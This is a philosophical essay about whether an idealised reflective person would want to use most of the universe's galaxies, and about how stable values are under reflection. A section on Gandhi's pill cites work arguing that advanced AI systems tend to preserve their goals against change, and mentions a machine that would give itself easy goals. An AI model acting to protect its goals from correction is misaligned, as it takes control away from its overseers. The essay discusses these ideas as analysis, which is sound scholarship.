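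These surveys are evidence against the idea that nearly everyone already wants as much as possible of every good thing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people's values call for using other galaxies. Someone who puts ideal happiness at 75 out of 100 is judging how happy one life should be, and could still want a trillion such lives. Asking people about their ideal lives also draws out their strongest wishes, whereas the marginal argument needs only a weak wish that is never fully satisfied. In the worked example, Marta would have told any interviewer about her local goods and probably forgotten to mention the project.

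The answers aren't very stable either. The median lifespan that Peruvians chose with the youth pill was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while the Chinese median fell from about 200 to 120. The samples were different and the second study screened out inattentive participants, but differences that large suggest many people had no settled view. Few had thought for more than a few minutes about living for centuries, and none had the knowledge or patience of an idealised self. Their answers are still evidence of where reflection would begin, and they matter more on theories that keep the idealised Marta close to the actual one.

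The marginal argument predicts that people will give away a growing share of their money as they get richer, so billionaires' giving is a further test of it. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, that would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the capital. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6% of this estimated income. The essay presents this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not make people much more altruistic, especially if technology gives them new ways to spend money on themselves.

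The figure is a weaker guide to what people would want if they had galaxies. Billionaires keep much of the money they don't give away invested, perhaps for later gifts, for their heirs or for the power it brings. They also control only a tiny fraction of one planet's resources. In the worked example, Marta would spend nothing on the cosmic project until she had nearly 100,000 galaxies, so her spending before then couldn't show whether she cared about the project at all.

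Forethought thinks reflection with the help of advanced AI might plausibly make people much more likely to adopt linear views, but nobody has been able to test this. MacAskill doesn't assume it would happen even to him. He thinks he would be much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the cosmos if humans, aliens and AIs all tended to reach the same values under good conditions. Otherwise, he expects his considered preferences to stay closer to today's common sense.

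## Reasons a reflective person might leave most of the universe alone

Premise 4 is that nothing else Marta values would hold her back. She might have a scruple about her own conduct, like a surgeon who refuses to kill one patient for organs that would save five but agrees that it would be better if the five lived. Or she might think a universe full of choirs is worse than one with most of its galaxies untouched. She can tell which concern she has by imagining she learns that somebody else has already filled the galaxies without wronging anyone. She would be glad if she objected only to what she would have had to do, and sorry if she wanted the galaxies left alone.

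### Leaving a dead planet as it is

Philosophers have discussed untouched worlds mainly in connection with terraforming, which means changing a planet's environment so that people can live there. Schwartz (2012), in *On the Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, outlines how engineers might do this to Mars. They could spread dust on the poles so that the frozen carbon dioxide there absorbs more sunlight, evaporates and traps heat. They could also steer icy asteroids into the planet to supply water, then introduce engineered bacteria to start making oxygen. The process might take hundreds of years.

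If Mars has native life, even microbes, many people would want to spare it. A lifeless Mars is a harder case, and more relevant to Marta, because most of the matter she could use is probably lifeless too. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues for restraint even then. In *The ethics of terraforming* (1999), he called such projects "arrogant vandalism". In *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (2017), a Nautilus article, he argues that people who would remake a planet show two vices. The first is insensitivity to beauty, since flowing water would destroy a landscape that includes a volcano two and a half times the height of Everest. The second is hubris. Sparrow thinks we can judge whether an ambition is too great by asking how far we would fall if we failed, and that people who treat their own planet badly should not make a home of another.

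Stoner (2022), in a survey also called *The Ethics of Terraforming*, finds the argument plausible but points out that people could admire Mars, study it humbly, and change it with regret for the sake of something more important, without showing either vice. An idealised Marta might approach the galaxies in the same way. But Sparrow also asks for moderate ambitions, and it is hard to see how a plan for 20 billion galaxies could be moderate.

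Stoner prefers two other arguments. One comes from the ethics of research. If scientists found an island of living dinosaurs and killed them all for dissection, they would learn some anatomy but make every other study impossible. NASA avoids this mistake by storing most of its material from the asteroid Bennu for future scientists. Terraforming would destroy much of the evidence about the history of Mars, including evidence that could answer questions nobody has yet asked.

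Stoner's other argument starts from White Sands, a desert of gypsum dunes in New Mexico. He thinks it would be wrong to irrigate the dunes and plant them with something livelier. Following the philosopher Holmes Rolston, he holds that land is worth protecting if it is extreme, historically important or beautiful. Many parts of Mars meet at least one of these criteria, and terraforming would alter all of them because it changes the whole planet.

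Neither argument would protect most of the universe. A civilisation could study a very large sample of galaxies and keep thousands more for later. Only exceptional places pass Rolston's tests, and most of 20 billion galaxies can't be exceptional. Marta could protect the finest spirals and still use nearly everything else.

Marta would also have a reason to spare the ordinary galaxies if lifeless places mattered in themselves. Lindquist (2022), in *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, argues that places like Mars do have moral status. One of his conditions is that no outside purpose governs the place. An untouched dead planet would meet this condition, as would billions of others, though a quarry presumably would not. On such a view, the reason for restraint applies to each world separately. How much it restrains Marta depends on what competes with it, since a small value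 on every untouched galaxy can outweigh a project that is nearly complete, but not one whose value keeps growing.

Schwartz doubts that anyone has shown that terraforming a lifeless planet would be wrong. He points out that environmentalists who value living things, species or ecosystems find none of these on a sterile world. If anything, their reverence for life is a reason to spread it there.

More urgent goals can also outweigh preservation. Stoner describes the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb's example of a newly found pyramid containing an elixir that is our best hope of curing cancer. Extracting it would destroy the pyramid and has only a 30% chance of success, but Gottlieb thinks we should try. He compares this to settling Mars as a refuge in case people on Earth die out. Stoner answers that deflecting asteroids and developing vaccines would protect humanity sooner and more cheaply. Even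 if Gottlieb is right about Mars, a few well-separated refuges would provide most of that safety. To justify using the billionth galaxy, Marta would need to think that more flourishing, like survival, can outweigh preservation.

### Developing one eighth

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that people develop no more than one eighth of the solar system and leave the rest as wilderness. This limit would still leave plenty to use, because one eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

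The fraction comes from a calculation about growth. If industry uses 3.5% more each year, its use doubles in about

ln 2 / ln 1.035 ≈ 20 years.

In 400 years there would be 20 doublings, which multiply use by 2^20, or about a million. By then, Elvis and Milligan estimate, industry would have reached the limit. If it carried on growing at the same rate, it would need only three more doublings to use everything:

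1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 1.

That would take 60 years. The limit therefore serves as a warning, early enough for people to change an economy that depends on growth. A limit of one half would leave them only 20 years.

Elvis and Milligan worry more about running out of resources than about protecting nature, and they accept that the rule might lapse if growth stopped being exponential. They also mean it to be flexible, and Milligan calls it a "conversation shaper". According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, a large population on Mars might develop more than an eighth of the planet in return for protecting more of the asteroid belt.

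Their one-eighth rule covers only the solar system, and the reasoning behind it doesn't apply to other galaxies. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the region they occupy can't keep doubling every 20 years. If they spread outwards at a steady speed, its volume grows with the cube of the time. They would fill one eighth of the final volume when they were halfway to the edge, since (1/2)^3 = 1/8. Filling the rest would take at least as long again, so people would have billions of years of warning instead of 60. If Marta kept to one eighth anyway, she would be using 2.5 billion galaxies, which falls short of a drastic reconfiguration but is still a very large intervention in the universe.

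### Whether leaving nature alone avoids a choice

Once Marta can decide what happens to a galaxy, leaving it alone is a choice she needs a reason to make. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people who refuse to influence what later generations will value. Chance, natural selection and people with fewer scruples will then shape those values instead, and he doesn't think these are better in principle than deliberate choice. Natural processes have produced parasitic wasps, smallpox and forest fires that burn deer to death, and they operate regardless of who suffers. Carlsmith has a lot of sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it fully, because he worries that it encourages a harsh alienation from the natural world.

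If any of the 20 billion galaxies contain animals like ours, not interfering would leave a great deal of suffering in place. This is a strong objection to a rule against interfering anywhere, but it gives no reason to interfere with lifeless galaxies, where nothing suffers. Stoner thinks the best argument for altering the climate of Mars, which he takes from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay, is also about rescuing living things. If a few microbes survive there from a warmer and wetter time, we could restore the conditions in which they used to thrive, even if those conditions didn't suit us. Stoner compares this to visitors from space deflecting an asteroid heading for a living Earth. They would be right to act, and they wouldn't need to settle the planet afterwards.

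If life turned out to be common and mostly miserable, rescuing it might become an enormous project. Even then, Marta would change galaxies for the sake of the creatures in them, and she could leave the empty ones as they were.

### What Marta may do to other people

The writer C. S. Lewis worried about a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would care about. He called its members the conditioners. He thought parents who pass on values they believe to be true are like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would not regard any values as true, so he compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. If Marta decided who would live in every galaxy, she would have the conditioners' power.

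Carlsmith shares some of this worry, but he thinks Lewis counts too many things as tyranny. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is very glad to exist. You have affected what the future will value, but you haven't brainwashed Alice, because she never existed. Bob isn't your slave either, even if you predicted all his choices, because he makes them for his own reasons. But Carlsmith thinks a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might well be a tyrant. Anyone who creates people must also consider what they will be owed, whether they will be happy with the values they were given, and whether people already alive object.

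People who already exist have stronger claims. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks firing the dart is permissible. But if a law-abiding woman likes paperclips and stacks boxes of them in her backyard, nobody may use the dart on her just because her values are odd. Using it on the Nazi is permissible because he is about to commit murder.

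By the same reasoning, having a better use for a galaxy wouldn't entitle Marta to evict the peaceful aliens who live there. Carlsmith (2024) hopes humans will be a species that aliens wouldn't fear the way we fear machines that turn everything into paperclips. A naive utilitarian might find this restraint hard to justify. If other people's values matter only for their effects, then brainwashing an Alice who already exists is as good as creating Bob instead of her, whenever both lead to the same amount of happiness.

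These limits apply only where there is somebody to protect, so they don't rule out using an empty galaxy, though other people may still have a claim to it. If Marta needed the consent of everyone on Earth before she used any galaxy, one person could keep them all empty by vetoing every plan. That would impose one person's wish on everybody who wanted to use them, so fairness seems to favour sharing the galaxies out over leaving them idle.

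Marta might also refuse to rule. Many people distrust anyone who seeks great power, partly because of dictators such as Stalin and partly because they fear what power does to those who have it. Carlsmith thinks we easily forget these lessons when we picture the world as a contest for resources between agents with different utility functions. He also distinguishes trying to become a dictator from being willing to accept power if it had no downsides, ethical or otherwise. He thinks the two are so different that it sounds strange to say someone who is merely willing to accept power "wants" it. Marta could be such a person, who would never fight for the galaxies but might accept them if everyone freely agreed.

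Refusing to rule also carries risks. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that unrestrained competition rewards whoever will sacrifice everything else for power, until art, love and even consciousness are gone. He wants a "Gardener over the entire universe" to prevent this by promoting human values. Carlsmith replies that such a gardener might turn out to be another Stalin, a danger Alexander acknowledges. Even if Alexander is right that someone must keep order, a gardener could stop people from destroying one another and still leave most of the universe alone.

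Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, advises anyone who gains control of the first very powerful AI not to leave their fingerprints on the future, meaning that they shouldn't favour their own present values over other people's, or over what people might come to value as their moral understanding improved. Critics object that no method of developing people's values is neutral, so whoever picks the method leaves fingerprints anyway. Carlsmith notes a related problem with coherent extrapolated volition, which would give the decisive influence to people alive today, a tiny fraction of everyone who may ever live. But this dispute is about whose values should shape the future, so someone could take Soares's advice and still hope that people would eventually choose to settle every galaxy.

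The same is true of rights, consent and the refusal to rule. They limit how Marta may bring about a large future, but they don't make a small one better. Suppose she wakes from a long sleep and finds that people have settled the galaxies by fair agreement, without harming any aliens. If these were her only scruples, she would be delighted. She may also care about a civilisation's history, and rank a universe settled by agreement above an identical one taken by conquest. But that would be a reason to prefer the fair version of the large future, not to want the galaxies empty.

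### Keeping the future human

Some people want the future to stay recognisably human. Moorhouse calls these "humanity forever" views. People who hold them might see a future in which artificial successors make the decisions as empty of everything we care about now, even if the successors reflected carefully on morality and did nothing we would find offensive. Others think a great future would have to differ radically from the present, both in its values and in who lives there. Moorhouse's example is Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity. Both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should come afterwards.

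Marta's attachment to human life would lead her to reject galaxy Joe's mirrors and the sugar-cube-sized computers of bliss, but it wouldn't necessarily stop her from filling the galaxies with towns, schools and buses. Bostrom's more cautious calculation allowed for ten billion biological people around every star, so someone who loves ordinary people could still use up a great many stars.

Marta would have a reason to hold back if she thought people could not settle most of the universe and stay human. A message to the Andromeda galaxy and a reply would take about five million years, more than ten times as long as our species has existed, and the settlers' descendants could change beyond recognition in that time. Those who redesigned themselves to spread faster might also crowd out those who didn't. If Marta wanted above all to keep humanity recognisable, she might prefer it to stay around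 a few nearby stars. She could instead try to fix the settlers' nature in advance, but then she would be acting much like one of Lewis's conditioners.

People who welcome successors can reply that strangeness is a poor test of value. A species without a sense of humour that valued new experiences only to the extent that they resembled its own would see little point in laughter. We might be making the same mistake about experiences we have never had. The present would also seem alien to an ancient Roman, and most of us are glad that the Romans couldn't fix their morals permanently.

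But strangeness doesn't guarantee value either. A machine that registers success whenever it makes a paperclip may feel nothing, just as labelling a light switch's two positions "pleasure" and "pain" would not make the switch feel either one. Marta therefore needs a reason to trust successors she can't understand. Moorhouse suggests that she might expect them to converge on whatever is really valuable, or to develop much as her own values would under ideal reflection. In either case she could welcome a universe full of them.

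He also describes a person who is satisfied as long as her own part of the universe is the way she likes it and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. She might get both through trade, since she asks for so little. Moorhouse thinks views like these may be harder to defend than they first appear, though not hopeless. If Marta held this view, she could leave most of the universe alone and not mind whether strangers filled it or it stayed empty.

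### Which kinds of restraint would last

Whether Marta's restraint survives reflection depends largely on whether she values it for its own sake or as a means to something else. If she leaves the galaxies alone because she might handle them badly, her reason weakens as she learns more. If she is saving them for scientists, her reason weakens as they finish their work. Carlsmith notes that people who expect a glorious technological future also expect it to remove much of the ignorance and weakness that made caution wise. Marta should be slow to conclude that she has outgrown these reasons, since an overconfident person would think so too. But they are only reasons to wait, and she might at some point be right to stop.

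A reasoner who likes simple principles may also start treating ends as means. Ngo's utilitarian did this with honesty, and could do the same with wilderness by arguing that wild places are good because people enjoy them, so a galaxy nobody will ever visit has no value. Stoner's reaction to White Sands suggests that he would disagree. He isn't confident that he will ever go back, but says he would still want the dunes preserved even if he were sure he wouldn't return.

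The utilitarian could answer that Stoner acquired this feeling on a small planet where wild land is scarce, and that it makes no sense in a universe with far more wilderness than anyone could use. But Marta's love for her children also has an origin, and explaining it gives her no reason to stop loving them. If she cares about wilderness in the same way, she can accept the explanation and still want to preserve the wilderness.

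A person who prefers simple principles can still favour restraint. "Take no more than you need" is as simple as "create as much happiness as you can". It explains why Marta disapproves of overfishing and of passengers who put their bags on empty seats. If she came to hold it for its own sake, she would leave nearly all the galaxies alone, unless she decided that people who don't yet exist can need them.

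## What makes a set of values stable under reflection

Two versions of Marta could each think for a thousand years and reach different views. One wants galaxies full of choirs, while the other has adopted the principle "take no more than you need" and wants nearly all the galaxies left alone. According to premise 5, the first Marta would still want her choirs after another thousand years of thought. The premise is false if she would drift towards the second Marta's view, move on to a third, or never stop changing her mind.

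### Reflection as a rule

We can picture reflection as a rule, R, that takes the values V a person holds now and gives the values R(V) she holds after one more round of thought. A reflective endpoint is then a set of values that the rule leaves unchanged:

R(V) = V.

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. It raises four separate questions:

- Does the rule have a fixed point, and would the person ever reach it?
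- Does it have only one?
- If something pushes her slightly away from it, does she return?
- If reflection involves several kinds of step, does the result depend on their order?

A simple rule shows how the answers can come apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of anyone's psychology. Let w be the weight Marta gives to cosmic aims, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else matters), and let each round of reflection change it to

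w + w(1 − w)(w − 0.4).

If w is above 0.4, the last factor is positive and the weight rises, perhaps because Marta already cares enough about distant galaxies to start seeing her other concerns as instances of that one. Below 0.4, the weight falls as she gradually explains away her concern for the galaxies. The factors w and 1 − w keep the changes small when w is near 0 or 1. If w starts at 0.41, the first round adds 0.41 × 0.59 × 0.01, or about 0.0024, which she would hardly notice.

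| Rounds of reflection | Marta who starts at 0.39 | Marta who starts at 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.390 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.371 | 0.430 |
| 10 | 0.319 | 0.489 |
| 15 | 0.199 | 0.669 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.954 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

After thirty rounds of reflection, one Marta cares about almost nothing but the cosmos and the other hardly cares about it. Each endorses her own values, in the sense that more reflection of the same kind would not change them.

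This rule's fixed points are 0, 0.4 and 1. Small deviations shrink by about 40% a round near 0 and by about 60% near 1, but they grow by about 24% a round near 0.4. Marta therefore stays at 0.4 only if she starts at exactly that weight and nothing ever disturbs her. Nobody could measure a person's concerns to within 0.02, so even someone who knew the rule perfectly couldn't predict where Marta would end up if she started near 0.4.

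To see how order matters, suppose two experiences affect her before the rounds begin. A book about the long-term future moves her weight halfway to 1, and having children halves it. If she starts at 0.4 and reads the book first, she goes to 0.7 and then to 0.35. If she has the children first, she goes to 0.2 and then to 0.6. The experiences are the same, but reflection will take her to 0 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

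A different rule replaces w with 1 − w. Marta might follow it if she always found the objections to her present view as convincing as she used to find the view itself. If she starts at 0.3, she moves to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and so on for ever. The rule's only fixed point is 0.5, which she never reaches unless she starts there.

Any rule for revising a weight on a scale from 0 to 1 has a fixed point if it makes no sudden jumps. It can't lower a weight of 0 or raise a weight of 1, so it must leave some weight on the scale unchanged. But real values aren't a single number, and people acquire new concepts. If each round of thought turned up something new to care about, there might be no last round. So we are assuming that Marta's values have an endpoint, and even if they do, she may never reach it.

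### Gandhi and the pill

The usual argument that values are stable comes from a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, and he thinks killing is terrible. If he took the pill, he would be glad afterwards, but he makes the decision using the values he has now.

Writers on AI have extended this reasoning to anything that pursues a goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its future versions share them, so an agent with nearly any goal has a reason to preserve it. The review draws on Bostrom and on Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro expected self-improving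 systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions.

If the argument applies to people, once Marta wants the choirs, she has a reason to go on wanting them, but also a reason to stop thinking. Suppose a universe of choirs scores 100 by her present values and an empty one scores 0. If she acts now, she gets 100. If another thousand years of thought has a 30% chance of leading her to leave the universe empty instead, waiting has an expected score of 70. She should refuse to think further for the same reason that Gandhi should refuse the pill. Her values would then last only because she had protected them from reflection, whereas premise 5 claims that they would survive it.

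She would choose differently if she regarded the choirs as her best guess about what to want, because a person has less reason to protect her present values the more provisional she considers them. Gandhi, for example, is sure that killing is wrong, but he might welcome reading about whether insects can suffer, even though it could change what he cares about.

The argument therefore works best for an agent whose goals are already settled. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios based on it tend to treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Marta starts with a jumble of concerns, and on some subjects she may have no preference to protect. The philosopher Brian Kim cites research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they make each decision. He proposes a minimal standard of rationality that requires coherence only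 in relation to a particular goal. A person could meet that standard in every decision and still want different things in different years.

Even an agent with one settled goal might serve that goal better by giving it up. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this type need an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making success more likely, keeping a goal usually promotes it, but not always. For example, if a powerful neighbour promised to fill a billion galaxies with choirs on condition that Marta stopped caring about choirs, then by her present values she should accept.

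Small changes to values are harder to guard against than a large one like that caused by Gandhi's pill. Suppose Marta gives cosmic aims a weight of 0.2. She would refuse a pill that raised it to 0.9, but she would accept one that raised it by 0.05 and also improved her memory. Fourteen such pills would take her from 0.2 to 0.9. Each choice could be reasonable by the values she held at the time, yet the original Marta would be appalled by the values she ended up with.

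Marta might try to prevent this by deciding never to go above 0.3. But by the time she reached 0.3, she would be a slightly different person, and 0.35 would look as harmless to her as 0.25 once did. The limit would hold only if she cared about having a limit, or had given someone else the power to enforce it. So her values may not last, even if every version of her wants to preserve them.

### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

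Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies on means-rationality alone, so it succeeds only if a person who drops a goal is failing to take some means to a goal she has. They say this is not true of her at any time.

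In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday there is no cake to eat, and that night she decides to abandon the goal. When a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she no longer has the goal and declines.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic thinks she is irrational at that moment, even though she won't care by the second day, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button.

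The paper answers that means-rationality normally forbids people to deprive themselves of means they will need, but not when the means is having the goal itself. If Marian fails, she does so only once she no longer has the goal. The critic considers this irrelevant, because neglecting a necessary step can be irrational even before a person has failed at anything.

An older dispute about means and ends is relevant here. Suppose someone intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it, but doesn't intend to take the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to fix this. She can intend the step, give up the end, or stop believing that the step is necessary. The third seems less rational than the others, but on the "wide-scope" reading all three satisfy the requirement of instrumental rationality. Way's *Defending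 the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* defends a version of this reading, on which rationality requires a person either to intend the necessary means or not to intend the end. By that standard, Marian is irrational if she leaves the button alone while still intending to have a blue wall, but not if she has already given up that intention.

Reflection usually resembles the second case. Marta thinks about the choirs until she finds that she no longer wants them, rather than arranging to stop wanting them while she still does. From then on, she has no goal that she is neglecting. A separate rule against reconsidering one's intentions too easily would count against her, but *Reconsidering Intentions* argues that such rules are either superfluous or invalid, because ordinary reasoning about means already covers long projects just as it covers any other extended action.

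Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes a person more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect an agent to keep its goals, but he denies that rationality requires it to. He imagines the last human on Earth, whose goal is to have consistent values. She decides that consistency doesn't matter in itself and adopts inconsistent values. If consistency had been making her life better, she is now worse off, but she hasn't failed to take the means to any goal she has. Premise 2 relies on Marta's wish for a single consistent ranking, and she could revise that wish in the same way.

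Gandhi and Ronya differ partly in how they score the future. Gandhi scores it by the values he has now. Someone who scored each future day by whatever values she would have on that day would be very easy to change. She would gladly take a pill that made her perfectly content with an empty universe, since the empty universe would then score 100. One participant in the discussion noted that a machine built to score the future this way would immediately try to give itself very easy goals. Most people wouldn't take such a pill, so they must judge the future at least partly by what they care about today. But they also expect to change, and hope to approve of some of the changes, so they aren't quite like Gandhi either.

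### Endorsement comes cheap

Carlsmith thinks that Marta's approval of the endpoint she reaches doesn't show that she has found her real values, since a brainwashed Marta would approve of her brainwashing too.

Anyone can make her values stable by removing whatever in her might lead her to change them. If Marta wants to eat bricks and has no urge to reconsider, more reflection won't change her mind, but we learn nothing from this about the Marta who drives the bus. Instability doesn't show that values are mistaken, either. Of the three Martas in the worked example, only the one at 0.4 cares about both the galaxies and her family, and only her values don't survive a small disturbance.

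Some experiences change what people value without telling them anything new. Carlsmith's egoist novel, which converts its readers without stating a falsehood, may be one of them. Another of his examples is a bliss machine. People who spend time in it regularly come to believe that this is the highest good, because the machine sends such strong reward signals to their brains. Travel, good food and falling in love produce the same kind of signals. Suppose Marta now cares more about her children and her choir than about pleasure, but learns that she too would be converted if she tried the machine. One could say that it would give her an addiction she endorsed, or that it would show her how good bliss really is, which is what she would say afterwards.

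Even when such influences are small, steady pressure from them can undo an endpoint that would survive one large shock. Suppose that Marta follows the first rule and has reached a weight of 1, where reflection corrects small disturbances, but her surroundings lower the weight a little after each round. If they lower it by 0.06, she settles at about 0.83. If they lower it by 0.07, it falls all the way to 0, because reflection never adds more than about 0.066 in a single round. Marta might therefore need protection from advertising, flattery and boredom for as long as she kept reflecting.

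Carlsmith also raises the stranger possibility that some idea would take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he did to avoid it. Reflection would then have a single endpoint, which would survive disturbances and which he would reach whatever order he took things in. But that endpoint might still be more like an infection than an insight, and he doubts that idealising subjectivists could tell the difference. People who believe in independent value could at least say what had gone wrong, although they might not be able to detect it. Carlsmith also thinks the scenario fits awkwardly with Hume's view, on which fully informed minds could presumably value anything.

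### The order of books and breakfasts

In ordinary life, much of what people care about depends on the order of events. Carlsmith imagines that you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to train as a doctor in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you might have found Suzy's interests dull.

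Beliefs about facts needn't depend on order in this way. A person who follows the rules of probability multiplies her initial odds by a number for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. But there is no such rule for values. Having children changes what Marta notices in a book of philosophy, and the book changes what she hopes for from her children. Even if she eventually reads everything, her early reading may have determined how she responds to the rest.

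Marta could ask what she would value after having the experiences in each possible order, but twenty experiences can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Even if she could go through them all, she might find that 60% of the resulting versions of her wanted the galaxies filled and 40% wanted them empty. She could take a vote among them, but she would first have to decide that voting was the right way to settle the question.

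A person's views about method may also be unsteady. One proposed way to resolve moral conflicts is a moral parliament, in which representatives of different outlooks debate, bargain and vote. In Carlsmith's example, the kind of parliament Bob would set up depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast and which books he had read. If we ask Bob which of these circumstances best reveals how he really wants to decide, his answer may also depend on the weather. Carlsmith allows that the differences might cancel out, so that Bob reaches much the same conclusions every time. But he doesn't think we can assume that people already have a definite plan for working out their values that reflection would only need to follow.

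### Values that belong to a whole way of life

The rule R treats a person's values as something separate from the rest of her, which reflection can take out, revise and put back. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that human values, at least at present, aren't separate in this way. Part of being someone's friend is noticing him in the street more readily than an acquaintance. You also have skills you use with him and memories that bring him to mind, and these can revive a friendship that has started to fade. If you lost all of that and kept only a warm feeling when you saw him, the feeling might soon fade.

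Even a taste for blueberries depends on more than desire. You have to know what blueberries are, and you learned that partly by picking them up. Your hands, your eyesight and your memory of where the bushes grow all play a part. Benson-Tilsen concludes only that, for someone with different hands to value blueberries, something would have to play the part that hands play now.

The idealised Marta may have lost much of what her values consist of. If she never gets tired, never forgets anything and can talk to a million people at once, she has little use for many of the habits that make up her friendships. She might still say that friendship matters, but mean something the bus driver wouldn't recognise. Benson-Tilsen allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its abilities. People can already do this to some extent, for example by leaving themselves a trusted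 note that a particular person is a good friend. But Marta would have to write her notes before the change, and they would preserve only what she thought to include.

Greater abilities may also disturb the balance of a mind. Human feelings and habits of judgement developed together, in brains of roughly one size and speed. If Marta remembered every slight perfectly, she might find it much harder to forgive. If she could vividly imagine every victim of an earthquake, she might not be able to think about anything else. Perhaps she could adjust her other faculties to compensate, but each adjustment would be another decision about what kind of person to become.

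Benson-Tilsen's other example concerns a person's method of reflection. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to decide whatever questions arise, including questions nobody has thought of. Suppose the members of parliament can't understand a new technology that shifts power away from them. They may continue to handle everything on their agenda well while the people who do understand the technology replace them. A commitment to a method lasts only if the method can handle new things, including new ways of thinking.

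Marta's method might be to talk things over with friends and sleep on every big decision. If she learned to think in ways her friends couldn't follow, their advice would gradually stop making a difference, and other values would guide the new thinking. She could try to prevent this by banning unfamiliar ways of thinking, but Benson-Tilsen points out that whoever enforced the ban would have to understand what they were looking for.

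So if her method is to last, it must be open to ideas nobody has had yet. That makes the result very hard to predict, and the more open the method is, the harder prediction becomes. Benson-Tilsen says you could infer a parliament's ranking of possible worlds from its decisions afterwards, but working it out in advance might require simulating all its debates. This is awkward for premise 5, which predicts that one particular wish, for a rearranged universe, will survive whatever Marta learns.

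### Small steps and supervised copies

In a reply to Carlsmith, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way around the problem that a procedure can too easily approve of itself. People could improve themselves in very small steps, with each version approving the next, instead of looking for a procedure that approves of itself. The first steps would deal with urgent and obvious problems. People who no longer had to fend off disasters or compete with one another could probably choose the next step better than we can. Each version would only have to judge someone slightly different from itself, so nobody would need to trust a mind like galaxy Joe's.

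This would guard Marta against brainwashing and other sudden changes. Christiano thinks it becomes less useful after the first few steps, once people have dealt with the obvious problems and face hard questions about which improvements are best. Even the simplest steps involve judgements of value, because a person's desires conflict and an improvement may strengthen some at the expense of others. Even giving Marta unlimited free time, for example, might favour the side of her that likes to think alone over the side that is happiest when forty people are waiting for her to sing.

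Small steps also don't prevent the gradual drift from 0.2 to 0.9, because every version can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Marta could prevent this drift by letting her original self veto any step, but if that self never accepted a weight more than 0.05 from her own, no later version could go above 0.25. The veto would block moral progress as well as corruption. If she gave her original self a say but not a veto, she would have to choose how much of a say, and later versions that had drifted far enough might stop listening.

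Carlsmith's ghost, the patient version of himself that he trusts to advise him, could take a different precaution by copying itself and having the copies watch while one tried a risky experience or a change to its mind. If that explorer came out of the bliss machine wanting only to go back in, the others could keep out. They could also send several explorers through experiences in different orders to see how much the order mattered. A commenter on his essay proposed locking the explorers in a secure room and letting a supervisor read their conclusions only if the explorers could pass a lie detector test while denying that they had met a dangerous idea.

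The test would catch explorers who knew that something had gone wrong, but it would miss those whom the egoist novel had sincerely converted. The supervisors would have to judge by results, using the values that the explorers had left behind. If a slaveholder sent a copy of himself to live among enslaved people and it came back an abolitionist, the slaveholders who stayed behind might well decide that it had lost its mind. If they listened to its reasons, they might be converted too, and from outside that would look the same as an infection spreading. Supervisors can see that a change has occurred and how it happened, but they still have to decide whether it was an improvement.

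Another commenter suggested using reflection only where a person's views are vague, and protecting the convictions she would hate to lose. Carlsmith replied that such caution may be reasonable in general. It would suit Marta's love for her children and her hatred of cruelty, which she could place beyond revision. But she has no firm convictions about the galaxies, so she would leave that subject to reflection, and there her present values do least to limit the outcome. Her protected convictions would rule out some plans, such as galaxies of torture, but she could still choose choirs, mirror machines or empty space.

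Someone reflecting on her values would also have to stop at some point. Carlsmith describes a person who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information and asks what to do, the answer is whatever she would do in her current situation, but that is what she is trying to find out. She has no wiser self left to consult, and she can't determine from the facts whether she has finished reflecting. She can only decide what to do, and then whether to treat the matter as closed.

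## How people's values change in practice

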